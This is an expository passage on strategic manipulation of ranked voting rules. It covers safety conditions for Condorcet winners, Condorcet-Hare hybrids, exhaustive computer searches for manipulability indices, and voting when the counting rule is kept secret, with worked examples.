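Besides maximin and the Borda-based elimination rules Baldwin and Nanson, they cover three more rules that always elect a Condorcet winner:

- Ranked Pairs accepts pairwise results from the largest majority down, skips any that would complete a cycle, and elects the candidate left unbeaten.
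- Schulze compares two candidates by the strongest chain of pairwise results leading from each to the other, where a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.
- Kemeny finds the ranking of the candidates that disagrees least with the pairwise preferences on the ballots, and elects the candidate at the top.

Suppose a coalition wants to replace W with Q by making W lose to X. Voters who prefer W to Q aren't in the coalition, so those among them who also prefer W to X will still rank W above X. N(W>Q) is the number of voters who prefer W to Q, and N(W>Q,X) is the number who rank W above both Q and X.

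| Condition | What must hold for every rival Q | Rules it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | N(W>Q,X) > n/2 for every X | Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner |
| Set-safe | N(W>Q) − n/2 + the sum over every X of min(0, N(W>Q,X) − n/2) > 0 | Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny |
| Pair-safe | N(W>Q,X) > N(Q>W) for every X | Maximin, Ranked Pairs, Schulze |

Here X stands for any candidate other than W and Q, and W must be a Condorcet winner.

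A resistant winner still beats everyone after any manipulation, so the choice of rule doesn't matter. A set-safe winner W may lose some contests, but W's lead over Q must exceed the sum of those possible defeats. A pair-safe winner W may also lose to X, but always by less than Q loses to W.

Every resistant W is set-safe, and every set-safe W is pair-safe. If W is resistant, every term in the sum is zero, and W's majority over Q makes the total positive, so W is set-safe. If W is set-safe, keeping only one X in the sum gives N(W>Q) + N(W>Q,X) > n whenever that X could beat W. Since n − N(W>Q) = N(Q>W), this is the pair-safe condition. With three candidates there is only one X, so set-safe and pair-safe are equivalent.

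In the 100-voter election, 48 voters rank B above both A and C, but B would need 51 to be resistant. B isn't pair-safe, because 49 voters prefer A to B, and it isn't set-safe, because the set-safe sum is (51 − 50) + (48 − 50) = −1. B fails all three conditions only narrowly. If two of the three C>B>A voters sincerely put B first, B would be set-safe and pair-safe, and if all three did, B would be resistant.

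With four candidates, the two weaker conditions can come apart. Durand gives this example:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > B > C > D |
| 6 | B > A > C > D |
| 5 | C > A > B > D |
| 6 | D > A > B > C |

A is the Condorcet winner and is pair-safe but not set-safe. Suppose B's six supporters move A to the bottom of their ballots. A still beats B by 13 to 6, but now loses to C by 11 to 8 and to D by 12 to 7. Maximin still elects A, whose worst defeat is 12 to 7, while B's is 13 to 6. Under Nanson, A's votes in the three pairings add up to a Borda score of 28, just below the average of 28.5, so Nanson eliminates A and later elects B.

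These conditions guarantee safety, but a winner who fails them isn't always in danger, because the coalition must also ensure that Q, and not X, gains from the cycle. In the centre squeeze from the discussion of Hare, 40 voters rank A>B>C, 13 rank B>A>C, 12 rank B>C>A and 35 rank C>B>A. Only 25 voters rank B above both rivals, so B is far from pair-safe. If 16 of A's supporters bury B, C beats B by 51 to 49, and Copeland returns a three-way tie. But no coalition can gain under maximin. If enough of A's supporters bury B to put B behind A, C faces at most 53 opponents in any contest, while A faces 60 against B, so they elect C, their last choice. If C's supporters buried B instead, they would elect A.

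### Copeland against Borda

In *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002) concluded that Borda is significantly more vulnerable to manipulation than Copeland. Green-Armytage notes that they considered only three candidates and assumed that every division of the voters among the rankings was equally likely.

The 100-voter election shows one reason for the difference. Under Borda, each A>B>C voter who buries B reduces B's lead, and 27 are enough to elect A even though B still beats C easily. Under Copeland, burying B does not change the winner until it reverses B's 97 to 3 win over C, which takes 48 voters and produces only a tie.

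Reyhani and colleagues' figures, which assume impartial culture, also show an advantage for Copeland, except with two or four voters, where the rules do equally well. But three-candidate elections favour Copeland, because a coalition facing a Condorcet winner can force a tie at best. With five or more candidates, such a coalition can win outright, so Copeland's advantage may not be as large.

### Using Hare to resolve the cycle

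Burying works by creating a cycle, so its success depends largely on how the rule chooses a winner from that cycle. If Copeland's three-way tie in the 100-voter election goes to the candidate with the highest Borda score, A wins, because the burying has also lowered B's score. If a Hare count breaks the tie, B wins, because B still has 48 first places, C is eliminated with three, and B then beats A by 51 to 49.

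Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, examines four rules that work in this way. They differ in how they combine Hare with the top cycle, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it:

- Benham eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until one of those left beats all the others.
- Woodall runs a full Hare count and elects the member of the top cycle who lasts longest.
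- Smith-AV removes everyone outside the top cycle and then runs a Hare count among the rest.
- Tideman alternates between removing candidates outside the top cycle and removing the one with the fewest first places.

With three candidates and no pairwise ties, all four elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Hare winner otherwise. A coalition can therefore manipulate them only where a coalition can also manipulate Hare. Suppose a coalition replaces a Condorcet winner W with Q under one of these rules. W still beats Q on the new ballots, so Q must have won through the Hare count. If Hare elects W from the sincere ballots, the same false ballots would also have worked under Hare. If Hare elects somebody else, a majority prefers W to that candidate and could have elected W under Hare by compromising. Hare is also always open to compromising when the sincere ballots form a cycle. Durand's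 2015 thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, reports that adding a first step that elects any Condorcet winner strictly reduces the manipulability of almost all classical rules.

Green-Armytage simulated elections with 99 voters. In some, voters and candidates had random positions on one or more issues and voters preferred the candidates nearest to them. In others, he assumed impartial culture. The table gives the percentage of elections that a coalition could manipulate with all its members casting the same ballot. The true figures may be higher, since members could also cast different ballots.

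| Preferences | Candidates | Woodall | Hare | Maximin | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issue | 3 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 39.5 |
| One issue | 6 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 69.4 | 99.8 |
| Two issues | 3 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 19.1 | 42.4 |
| Two issues | 6 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 59.9 | 96.4 |
| Impartial culture | 3 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 95.1 | 98.9 |
| Impartial culture | 6 | 31.2 | 40.5 | 99.8 | 97.9 |

Benham's figures match Woodall's in all six rows. Smith-AV and Tideman do slightly worse in some cases, and with six candidates and one issue they are a little more vulnerable than Hare, at 66.0 percent.

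According to Green-Armytage, the hybrids are resistant because burying W doesn't reduce W's first places while Q is still in the race. Even if the coalition creates a cycle, it is unlikely to succeed unless W has the fewest first places among the candidates in the cycle.

In a centre squeeze, W does have the fewest first places. When 16 of A's supporters bury B in the 40–13–12–35 election, a hybrid turns to the Hare count, eliminates B with 25 first places and elects A by 53 to 47. Maximin, unlike the hybrids, resists coalitions in that election. This helps explain why the hybrids gain so little over maximin when voters care about a single issue, since a popular centrist can then easily lose first places to candidates on both sides.

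The hybrids also inherit a vulnerability to the push-over strategy, because they aren't monotonic. In one of Green-Armytage's examples, seven voters rank A>B>C, ten rank B>C>A and six rank C>A>B, so the majority preferences form a cycle. C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 13 to 10. If two of the B>C>A voters put C first instead, A is eliminated with seven first places, and B beats C by 15 to 8 even though those two voters moved B down.

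## Exhaustive search over small elections

When there are only a few voters and candidates, a computer can calculate how often a voting rule is manipulable by checking every possible profile.

### The search step by step

For a given rule, m candidates and n voters, the program works as follows:

1. List all (m!)ⁿ profiles.
2. Count the ballots in each profile and record the sincere winner or winners.
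3. Take each voter in turn, replace her ranking with each of the m! − 1 other rankings, and recount with all other ballots unchanged.
4. Compare the new winners with the old ones by her true ranking, using a chosen test of gain.
5. If any false ballot by any voter passes the test, mark the profile as manipulable.
6. Divide the number of manipulable profiles by (m!)ⁿ.

The result is the Nitzan–Kelly index, named after the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jerry Kelly. It is the probability that at least one voter could gain by lying under impartial culture, where all profiles are equally likely. Each manipulable profile counts once, no matter how many voters can manipulate it or how many false ballots work.

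Copeland with three voters and three candidates is small enough to do by hand. Ties here go to the alphabetically first candidate. Of the 216 profiles, 12 have a majority cycle, which produces a three-way tie that A wins. In each of these, the voter who ranks A last can elect her second choice by swapping her top two candidates. In 12 other profiles, a voter whose favourite is A can create a cycle by burying the Condorcet winner. For example, if the voters rank A>B>C, B>A>C and C>B>A, B wins, but the first voter can elect A by submitting A>C>B. No other profile is manipulable, so the index is 24/216, or 11.1 percent.

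Kelly settled on counting profiles after considering other measures. One was how far a false ballot must be from the voter's true ranking, since people who know the voter might notice a large lie. But this doesn't distinguish between manipulable rules, because each has some profile in which a voter can gain by swapping two neighbouring candidates.

### How large the search is

| Candidates | Voters | Profiles | Recounts | Collections of ballots |
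|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 | 3,240 | 56 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,296 | 25,920 | 126 |
| 3 | 7 | 279,936 | 9,797,760 | 792 |
| 4 | 4 | 331,776 | 30,523,392 | 17,550 |
| 4 | 5 | 7,962,624 | 915,701,760 | 98,280 |

The number of recounts is the number of false ballots a program has to try if it takes no shortcuts. The last column gives the number of different collections of ballots, ignoring who cast which. If a rule treats all voters alike, the program only has to examine each collection once and weight it by the number of profiles it represents. With four voters, a collection of four identical ballots represents one profile, and a collection of four different ballots represents 24.

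If the rule also treats all candidates alike, renaming them doesn't affect whether a profile can be manipulated. This reduces the 1,296 profiles for three candidates and four voters to 24 patterns.

These shortcuts make exact results possible for larger electorates. Veselova and Karabekyan, in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, report exact indices for three candidates and up to 20 voters. Twenty voters can produce about 3.7 quadrillion profiles, but only 53,130 different collections of ballots if we ignore who cast each one.

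For larger elections, researchers draw profiles at random rather than checking all of them. With four candidates, Holliday and Pacuit checked every profile for four voters but sampled 10,000 profiles for five to 70 voters. Aleskerov and colleagues searched exhaustively for up to five voters. Sampling reduces the number of profiles, but the program still tries every false ballot in each one.

If the true index is p and the sample has N profiles, the standard error of the estimated index is √(p(1 − p)/N). For an index of 30 percent, a sample of 10,000 usually gives an estimate within about 0.9 percentage points of the true value, and a sample of a million within about 0.09. This is accurate enough to separate most rules, but not those with nearly identical indices.

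### Four voters and three candidates

Aleskerov and colleagues calculated the index for ten rules using several tests of whether a voter gains. Besides weak dominance, they used two tests that can compare any two sets of winners. Leximin compares the worst candidates in the two sets, then the second worst, and so on, while leximax starts with the best. For a voter who ranks A>B>C, B alone is better than a three-way tie under leximin but worse under leximax.

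The table gives the percentage of the 1,296 profiles that a single voter can manipulate. It adds Copeland and uses Coombs without the early stop.

| Rule | Weak dominance | Leximin | Leximax | Alphabetical tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| Hare | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 9.3 |
| Coombs | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| Copeland | 27.8 | 34.7 | 38.9 | 29.6 |
| Borda | 29.2 | 36.1 | 40.3 | 31.0 |
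| Baldwin and Nanson | 16.7 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 14.4 |

Maximin also comes to 16.7 percent by weak dominance.

Hare resists manipulation well in most comparisons, but it does badly in the first three columns because there are only four voters. If first places split 2–1–1, the two trailing candidates tie for last and are eliminated together, so the leader wins without any transfers. If they split 2–2–0, the leaders tie. Any other split gives someone a majority. Hare therefore always has the same outcome as plurality, and the same index.

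In the last column, the alphabetical order also settles ties for elimination, so only one of two tied candidates is eliminated and the other can receive transfers. This reduces Hare's figure to 9.3 percent, the lowest in the table. If the order applied only to ties for the win, Hare would again match plurality, at 18.5 percent.

Copeland is slightly less manipulable than Borda in every column. The difference is always the same 18 profiles, in which two voters rank A>B>C and two rank B>A>C, or the same pattern with the candidates relabelled. A and B tie under both rules. Under Borda, one A>B>C voter can elect A alone by submitting A>C>B, which takes a point from B. Under Copeland, B still beats C by three to one, so the tie remains.

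### Five and seven voters

The rules rank differently when the number of voters is odd. Copeland's index by weak dominance is then zero for three candidates, as proved earlier. With five voters, plurality's index is 37.0 percent and Hare's is 9.3 percent if candidates who tie for last place are eliminated together.

With seven voters, the split of first places determines both indices. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to assign the first places, and only two kinds of split matter.

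- **3–3–1 (420 ways).** Under plurality, the lone supporter of the third candidate can always break the tie in favour of whichever leader she prefers. Under Hare, her sincere ballot transfers and does this for her, and nobody can gain by lying.
- **3–2–2 (630 ways).** Under plurality, any of the four voters who don't support the leader can gain if she ranks the leader last, by switching to the other trailing candidate and forcing a tie. At least one of the four does so in 15 out of 16 cases. Under Hare, a switch works only if both supporters of one trailing candidate rank the leader last, because the second one's ballot must then transfer to the right candidate. This happens for at least one of the trailing candidates in seven out of 16 cases.

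The index is therefore 46.2 percent for plurality and 12.6 percent for Hare. In many of plurality's manipulable profiles, a voter has to lie to get the result that Hare's transfers would have given her for an honest ballot.

### Holliday and Pacuit's search

Holliday and Pacuit wrote a Python program to search for profiles that voters can manipulate under 11 methods: plurality, runoff, Hare, Coombs, Borda, Baldwin, two versions of Nanson, Copeland, maximin and Condorcet's method. They mainly studied voters who don't know which of several methods will apply, but they also report figures for single methods. They use n for the number of candidates and m for the number of voters, the reverse of the notation used here, so their "(3,7)-profiles" have three candidates and seven voters.

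Their single-method percentages, based on weak dominance, are lower than a full count gives:

| Rule and number of voters | Holliday and Pacuit | All profiles | Each collection of ballots counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, 4 | 25 | 29.2 | 19.0 |
| Plurality, 7 | 29 | 46.2 | 24.2 |
| Hare, 7 | 9 | 12.6 | 7.6 |

Holliday and Pacuit's definition corresponds to the "all profiles" column, whose 29.2 percent for Borda matches the figure from Aleskerov and colleagues. Holliday and Pacuit's own figures are lower than the correct ones, but higher than those obtained by counting each collection of ballots once, without weighting. Their figures are safer as a guide to the order of the rules than as exact probabilities. With seven voters, plurality is more than three times as manipulable as Hare on any of the three counts.

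An exhaustive search also finds specific examples. In Holliday and Pacuit's four-voter election, one false ballot works under ten methods. The voters rank the candidates A>B>C>D, B>D>C>A, C>A>B>D and C>A>B>D. When the first voter switches to B>D>C>A, the result changes from a win for C to a tie between B and C. The table gives the counts for A, B, C and D in that order.

| Count | Sincere ballots | After the switch |
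|---|---|---|
| First places | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| Last places | 1, 0, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |
| Borda points | 7, 7, 8, 2 | 4, 8, 8, 4 |
| Copeland score | +1, 0, +2, −3 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Most voters against (maximin) | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 4, 2, 2, 4 |

With sincere ballots, Hare eliminates D first, then A and B together, while Coombs eliminates D, then B, then A. After the switch, both methods eliminate A and D together, which leaves B and C tied at two votes each.

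The first voter keeps C in third place. She gives up on A, her favourite, and raises B, her second choice, just enough to tie with C. Condorcet's method is the only one on the list that she can't manipulate this way, because B and C tie head to head. There is no Condorcet winner before or after the switch, so all four candidates tie both times.

### From a small example to larger elections

An example found by searching four-voter elections can also be extended to much larger ones. Suppose 24 more voters join this election, one for each possible ranking of the four candidates. Each candidate gains six first places, six last places and 36 Borda points, and each two-way contest gains 12 votes on each side. After any eliminations, the new ballots are still divided equally among the remaining candidates. The differences between candidates therefore stay the same, so C still wins the sincere count,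 and the first voter can still force a tie between B and C. Adding such groups repeatedly gives examples with 28, 52, 76 and so on voters.

Holliday and Pacuit add a candidate by placing a new one at the bottom of every ballot. This candidate loses every contest, has no first places, and doesn't affect which of the others win in this example. They use these two steps to prove that for any election size, there is a larger one at which one false ballot works under all ten methods.

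Their proof assumes that adding the 24 voters never changes the winner under any of the 11 methods. This can fail for Coombs with the early stop, because the new voters can turn a majority into a minority. Suppose five voters choose among W, X, Y and Z. Three put W first, and each of them puts a different rival last. The other two put W last. W wins at once with three of the five first places. After the 24 voters are added, W has only nine of 29 first places. W also has eight last places, while each rival has seven, so Coombs eliminates W first. This problem does not affect the four-voter example, because no candidate has a majority while three or more remain, and the proof's conclusion stands.

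For rules that depend only on pairwise contests or Borda scores, adding two voters with opposite rankings extends an example of manipulation to a larger election. If one ranks A>B>C and the other C>B>A, each side of every two-way contest gains one vote, and every candidate gains two Borda points. An example with four voters therefore leads to examples for every larger even number, and an example with five leads to examples for every larger odd number. Holliday and Pacuit use this method to prove that voters can manipulate Borda, Baldwin and Nanson by weak dominance for every number of voters from four up. The two extra ballots wouldn't be neutral under plurality or Hare, because they add a first place for A and for C but none for B.

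These arguments prove that manipulable profiles exist at larger sizes, but they don't establish how common such profiles are, because the enlarged examples are a tiny fraction of all profiles.

### How the searches compare

The early searches covered few rules and used different conventions. Kelly broke ties alphabetically and found that voters can manipulate Borda in 51 of the 216 profiles with three voters and three candidates, and in 348 of the 576 with two voters and four candidates. He also sampled 50,000 randomly constructed rules for three voters and three candidates. On average, voters could manipulate these rules in about 204 of the 216 profiles, and the least manipulable rule in the sample could be manipulated in 184.

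Kelly also looked for the least manipulable rule that isn't a dictatorship. For three voters and three candidates, the lowest count he knew of was five manipulable profiles, for a rule that elects one particular voter's favourite almost every time. He used it to illustrate how poor such rules are. A low index is therefore not enough to recommend a rule.

*Manipulability measures of common social choice functions* (Smith's 1999 study, which found Borda especially manipulable) used random sampling and four different measures. Two rules based on pairwise contests, maximin and the uncovered set, were relatively immune to manipulation whether the manipulator knew everything about the other voters' preferences or nothing. The uncovered set elects every candidate who, for each rival, either beats that rival or beats someone who does. Without pairwise ties, it always includes the Copeland winners,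 so its relative immunity is indirect evidence in Copeland's favour.

Fuad Aleskerov and Eldeniz Kurbanov, also in 1999, broke ties alphabetically and calculated the index for more rules. Their figures for three and four voters match those Aleskerov and colleagues later published with the same tie-break, including 9.3 percent for Hare with four voters. Their figure for Borda with three voters is 23.6 percent, equal to Kelly's 51 out of 216.

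They also introduced other measures, such as the share of profiles in which exactly one voter can manipulate, exactly two can, and so on. Another, which they call freedom of manipulation, is the average share of a voter's possible false ballots that would help her. If few of them help, she is less likely to find one.

Later searches stopped breaking ties in advance. *Computing the Degree of Manipulability in the Case of Multiple Choice*, by Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues, studied 22 rules and published results for five. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, was the least manipulable almost regardless of the test and the number of voters. But when Aleskerov and colleagues added rules such as Hare, Coombs, Baldwin and Nanson in 2011, Black's rule rarely came first, so which rule looks best depends partly on which rules are compared.

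In the 2011 search, Hare and Nanson did best overall with three candidates. Hare had the lowest index by every test for eight, 14 and 20 voters, and Nanson for 16. With four candidates, the lowest index usually belonged to Hare, Nanson or Baldwin. Coombs rarely had the lowest index, but it had less freedom of manipulation than Hare in most cases. A profile is therefore more likely to be manipulable under Coombs than under Hare, but a voter who tries false ballots at random is less likely to find one that works.

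Veselova and Karabekyan include Copeland, which was not on that list, along with Hare, runoff, maximin and eight other rules. They break ties alphabetically. With three candidates and three to 20 voters, no rule has an index above 40 percent, and runoff, Hare and Baldwin are among the lowest. With a fixed tie-break, Copeland is no longer immune when the number of voters is odd.

*pref_voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) describes a Python package of tools for working with ranked ballots. With it, anyone can run such a search without programming each voting rule from scratch.

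### Ties and the number of voters

The treatment of ties has a large effect in small elections. With three voters, Copeland has an index of 11.1 percent under an alphabetical tie-break, 5.6 percent under leximin, 16.7 percent under leximax and zero under weak dominance. The leximin figure comes from the 12 cycles, in which a voter can replace a three-way tie with her second choice. The leximax figure comes from 36 other profiles, in which a voter can replace her second choice with a three-way tie.

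Reyhani (2013), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting Systems*, points out that the tie-breaking convention stops mattering for plurality and Borda when there are many voters, because ties become rare. This isn't true of Copeland, whose ties come mostly from majority cycles.

Ties also make the index rise and fall as the number of voters increases. By weak dominance, plurality's index with three candidates is 33.3 percent for four voters, 37.0 for five, 24.7 for six and 46.2 for seven. The drop at six comes from how six first-place votes can split. In a 2–2–2 split, all three candidates tie, and no voter can make her favourite the sole winner. In a 3–2–1 split, only the third candidate's lone supporter can gain, and only if she ranks the leader last.

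Aleskerov and colleagues found that the pattern repeats every two voters for Baldwin and Nanson and every six for Hare and Coombs. Comparing methods at a single number of voters can therefore be misleading. With four voters, Hare looks as bad as plurality, but with five, its index is about a quarter of plurality's.

### Impartial culture and the power of one vote

The index assumes impartial culture, which makes close elections more common than they really are. Aleskerov and Karabekyan (2015), in *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures in Impartial Anonymous Culture*, tested how much this matters by using the earlier assumption that every way of dividing the voters among the rankings is equally likely.

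The comparison used a million sampled elections for each number of voters, with three candidates and seven rules. For up to 20 voters, the two assumptions agreed on the least manipulable rule about 80 percent of the time. Under leximin, Nanson was usually the least manipulable when all collections were equally likely. Under leximax, Hare did best with few voters, but Nanson overtook it as the number grew.

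The choice of assumption affected the size of the index more than the choice among these three rules did. With about 30 or more voters, plurality was less manipulable when all collections were equally likely than Nanson was under impartial culture, although plurality was the most manipulable of the three rules compared and Nanson the least.

One voter can change a result only if it is already very close, so the index falls as the electorate grows. Under impartial culture, the winner's lead typically grows with √n, so for plurality and Borda the probability that the lead is small enough for one voter to overcome shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If all collections are equally likely, the lead is typically proportional to n, and the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 times as many voters, the index falls to about a tenth of its value in the first case and a hundredth in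 the second.

Aleskerov and Karabekyan's results fit this reasoning. When all collections were equally likely, Nanson's index was 1.2 percent for 100 voters, and it stayed close to 1/n as the number of voters, n, rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

The index is useful in practice for a committee, since seven members may well know each other's preferences and one of them can often change the result. In a large electorate, it mostly reflects how often elections are nearly tied. A rule with a low index there may still be open to manipulation by groups, such as the 27 voters who can elect A under Borda in the 100-voter election.

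## When voters do not know which rule will be used

A committee member who knows how her colleagues will vote still needs to know how the chair will count the ballots to find a false ballot that helps her. Holliday and Pacuit propose keeping the rule secret during the vote. The chair announces a set of possible rules, privately chooses one before seeing any ballots, and may reveal it after the vote. A false ballot that helps the voter under one rule may have no effect under another, or may give her a worse result.

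*Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty* (Elkind and Erdélyi, 2012) describes real cases where voters do not know the rule. University departments often ask graduate students to rank job candidates without telling them how the hiring committee reaches its decision. A conference chair may ask reviewers to rank the borderline papers before deciding how to combine the rankings. The paper's main example is a hiring committee whose members report their rankings in turn, so that the last member knows everyone else's ranking.

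Holliday and Pacuit distinguish three kinds of manipulation, from the most cautious voter to the least:

- **Sure:** the false ballot leads to a better outcome under every rule in the set.
- **Safe:** it leads to an outcome at least as good under every rule, and a better one under at least one.
- **Expected:** given a probability for each rule, it is more likely to improve the outcome than to worsen it.

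Every sure manipulation is safe, and every safe one is expected. "Better" means better by weak dominance unless stated otherwise.

### Sure manipulation

Suppose four voters rank A>B>C, B>C>A, C>A>B and C>B>A, and the first considers submitting B>A>C.

| Rules | Sincere winners | Winners after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, runoff, Hare, Borda, Copeland | C | B, C |
| Coombs, Baldwin, Nanson, maximin | B, C | B, C |

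If the chair's set contains only rules from the first row, the voter is sure to gain by lying. Adding a single rule from the second row removes that certainty. But this blocks only one lie in one profile, and the chair wants to block every lie in every profile.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that with three candidates and at least four voters, no profile allows a sure manipulation when the possible rules are Borda and Baldwin, or Borda and Nanson. A single voter can manipulate each of these rules on its own. The result still holds if Borda is replaced in either pair by "weak" Nanson, which also drops candidates with exactly the average Borda score.

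The proof for the Borda pairs shows that a lie that helps a voter under Borda never changes the result under the other rule.

1. Putting C first or A last never improves a Borda result for her. She must therefore swap two neighbours and submit B>A>C or A>C>B.
2. B>A>C moves a point from A to B. This helps only if it lifts B into a tie with C or breaks such a tie. A>C>B moves a point from B to C, which helps only if it pulls B down to A's level or breaks a tie between them. So two candidates share the lead either before or after the lie, and both of her ballots rank those two in the same order.
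3. Borda scores for three candidates add up to 3n. If two leaders have s points each, the third candidate has 3n − 2s, which is 3(s − n) fewer. The gap is a multiple of three, so it is at least three points. The lie moves no score by more than one, so the third candidate is last and below the average of n both times, while neither leader ever falls below it.
4. Baldwin and Nanson therefore drop the same candidate both times. The two leaders then meet in a contest where her false ballot counts exactly as her honest one did.

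In the four-voter example, the lie raises B's score from four points to five, tying B with C. Baldwin and Nanson eliminate A with or without the lie, which leaves B and C tied at two votes each.

The theorem doesn't cover optimists. In the first five-voter election used earlier to compare tests for ties, voter 1 turned a win for B into a three-way tie by submitting A>C>B. Baldwin and both versions of Nanson give the same results there as Borda, so if voter 1 is an optimist, the change is sure to help whichever of these four rules the chair uses.

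Nor does it extend to four candidates. Suppose three voters rank A>B>C>D, B>D>C>A and C>A>B>D, and the first submits A>D>B>C.

| Rules | Sincere winners | Winners after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | A, B |
| Baldwin, both versions of Nanson | A, B, C | A |
| Coombs | A, B, C | B |

The lie changes the Borda scores of A, B, C and D from 5, 6, 5 and 2 to 5, 5, 4 and 4. With honest ballots, Baldwin eliminates only D, leaving A, B and C in a cycle. After the lie, C and D tie for the lowest score and are eliminated together, and A then beats B by two votes to one. The voter gains under Borda, Baldwin and both versions of Nanson, so pairing Borda with Baldwin or Nanson no longer protects Borda from manipulation.

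Adding Coombs to the set means this lie is no longer a sure manipulation. After the lie, A, C and D have one last place each, so Coombs eliminates all three and the voter loses her favourite. Holliday and Pacuit's program found no sure manipulation against the set of Borda, Baldwin and Coombs in any profile with four candidates and three voters. All three rules are necessary, because each pair allows sure manipulation in some profile. Any such set can fail in larger elections, however. In the four-voter election from the exhaustive search, one lie works under every rule in this report except Condorcet's method.

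With three candidates and six voters, pairing Condorcet's method with Copeland rules out sure manipulation by either optimists or pessimists, so the Duggan–Schwartz theorem has no direct counterpart for sets of rules. The even number of voters matters because it means one ballot can turn a pairwise win into a tie but not into a defeat. For example, an optimist who ranks A>B>C can stop B from being the Condorcet winner by burying B. But B still beats A and only ties with C, so Copeland still elects B, alone or tied with C.

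A chair may settle for partial protection. Holliday and Pacuit report that with three candidates and seven voters, one voter can manipulate plurality in 29 percent of profiles, but in only 9 percent if she doesn't know whether the rule is plurality or Hare. The full count given earlier puts both figures higher, but the drop is just as steep. The lower figure is the same as Hare's own, because every lie that works under Hare with seven voters also works under plurality, so the chair could get the same protection by announcing Hare.

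### Safe manipulation

In the following election, a lie that helps a voter under one rule seriously harms that voter under another. Two voters rank C>B>A, two rank A>C>B and one ranks B>A>C. One of the C>B>A voters considers submitting B>A>C instead.

| Rule | Sincere winners | Winners after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | A | B |
| Borda | C | A |
| Maximin | A, C | A, B |

Under Hare, if she honestly reports C>B>A, B goes out first and A then beats C by three to two. If she instead reports B>A>C, C goes out first and B beats A by three to two, so she gets her second choice instead of her last. Under Borda, her honest ranking gives A, B and C five, four and six points, so her favourite, C, wins. The same lie changes the scores to six, five and four, so her last choice, A, wins. A milder lie, B>C>A, also elects B under Hare, but under Borda it turns C's win into a three-way tie. She therefore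 has no safe lie if the chair might use either rule.

Many lies carry no such risk. In the 100-voter election, 27 of the A>B>C voters can elect A under Borda by burying B. The same false ballots do not change the winner under plurality, runoff, Hare, Coombs, Baldwin, Nanson, Copeland or maximin. Up to 27 of A's supporters could therefore try this without knowing which of these rules applies, provided that everyone else votes sincerely.

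Uncertainty can even increase manipulation. With three candidates and seven voters, Holliday and Pacuit found more profiles open to safe manipulation when the rule might be Borda or Hare than when voters knew it was Borda, or knew it was Hare. Two profiles show how this happens:

- Four voters rank A>C>B and three rank C>A>B. Nobody can manipulate Hare, because A has a majority of first places. But under Borda A leads C by only 11 points to 10, so one of the three can force a tie by submitting C>B>A.
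- Three voters rank A>B>C, two rank B>C>A and two rank C>B>A. Nobody can manipulate Borda, because B leads by nine points to six and six. Under Hare, B and C tie for last place and go out together, which elects A. If one of the C>B>A voters puts B first, only C goes out, and B wins by four to three.

Neither lie affects the result under the other rule, so both are safe for a voter who doesn't know which rule applies. A safe lie needs to help under only one rule in the set, so a larger set gives the voter more chances to find one.

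The effect varies with the pair of rules and the number of voters. With six voters, pairing Borda with Hare gives fewer open profiles than Borda alone but more than Hare alone, while pairing Coombs with Hare gives fewer than either alone. Holliday and Pacuit doubt that any set of reasonable rules can eliminate safe manipulation, though a set of unreasonable rules can. Suppose the set includes, for every voter and every two candidates, a rule that elects whichever of the two that voter ranks higher. Any false ballot reverses the order of at least two candidates, and the rule for that voter and those two candidates then elects the one the voter likes less.

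### Expected manipulation

Suppose four voters rank A>B>C, A>C>B, B>A>C and B>A>C, and the rule is equally likely to be Coombs, Copeland or Hare. If everyone votes truthfully, A and B tie under all three. If the first voter instead submits C>A>B, A wins alone under Coombs and Copeland, but B wins alone under Hare, because A and C tie for the fewest first-place votes and are both eliminated. The lie is therefore not safe, but if a fair draw breaks ties, it raises A's chance of winning from one half to two thirds, and C cannot win.

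A better lie for her is A>C>B. A still wins alone under Coombs and Copeland, and the tie under Hare remains, so A's chance rises to five sixths. Holliday and Pacuit would call this lie "harmless", but it does not quite meet their definition of safe. They count an outcome as "at least as good" only if every new winner is at least as good as every old one, and an unchanged tie between A and B fails that test.

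Whether a voter should submit an insincere ballot depends on how much she values each candidate as well as on how many rules would make it help or hurt her. In the five-voter election above, Baldwin gives the same results as Hare. Under both, submitting B>A>C elects her second choice, B, instead of her last choice, C. Under Borda, it makes her favourite, A, lose. If the three rules are equally likely, she therefore has a two-thirds chance of getting B instead of C, but gives up a one-third chance of A. This is worthwhile only if she values B at more than halfway between C and A.

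### Finding one ballot that works under every rule

Hiding the rule might also protect an election by making a successful lie harder to find. Elkind and Erdélyi study a manipulator who knows all the other ballots and wants one ballot that makes a chosen candidate, Q, the sole winner under every rule on a list. For lists drawn from plurality, Borda, other positional rules, Copeland and maximin, a simple procedure finds such a ballot whenever one exists:

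1. Put Q first, and work out Q's final score under each rule.
2. Fill the next place with any remaining candidate whose score there would stay below Q's under every rule.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no candidate fits at some point, no ballot can succeed.

Under these rules, a candidate's score depends only on who stands above and below them on each ballot, so the procedure can compute it before filling the lower places. It gets stuck when every remaining candidate, if placed next, would match or beat Q under at least one rule. On any other ballot with Q first, the highest-placed of those candidates would have above them only candidates the procedure had already placed. That candidate would score at least as much as before and still match or beat Q. A longer list of such rules adds hardly any work for the manipulator.

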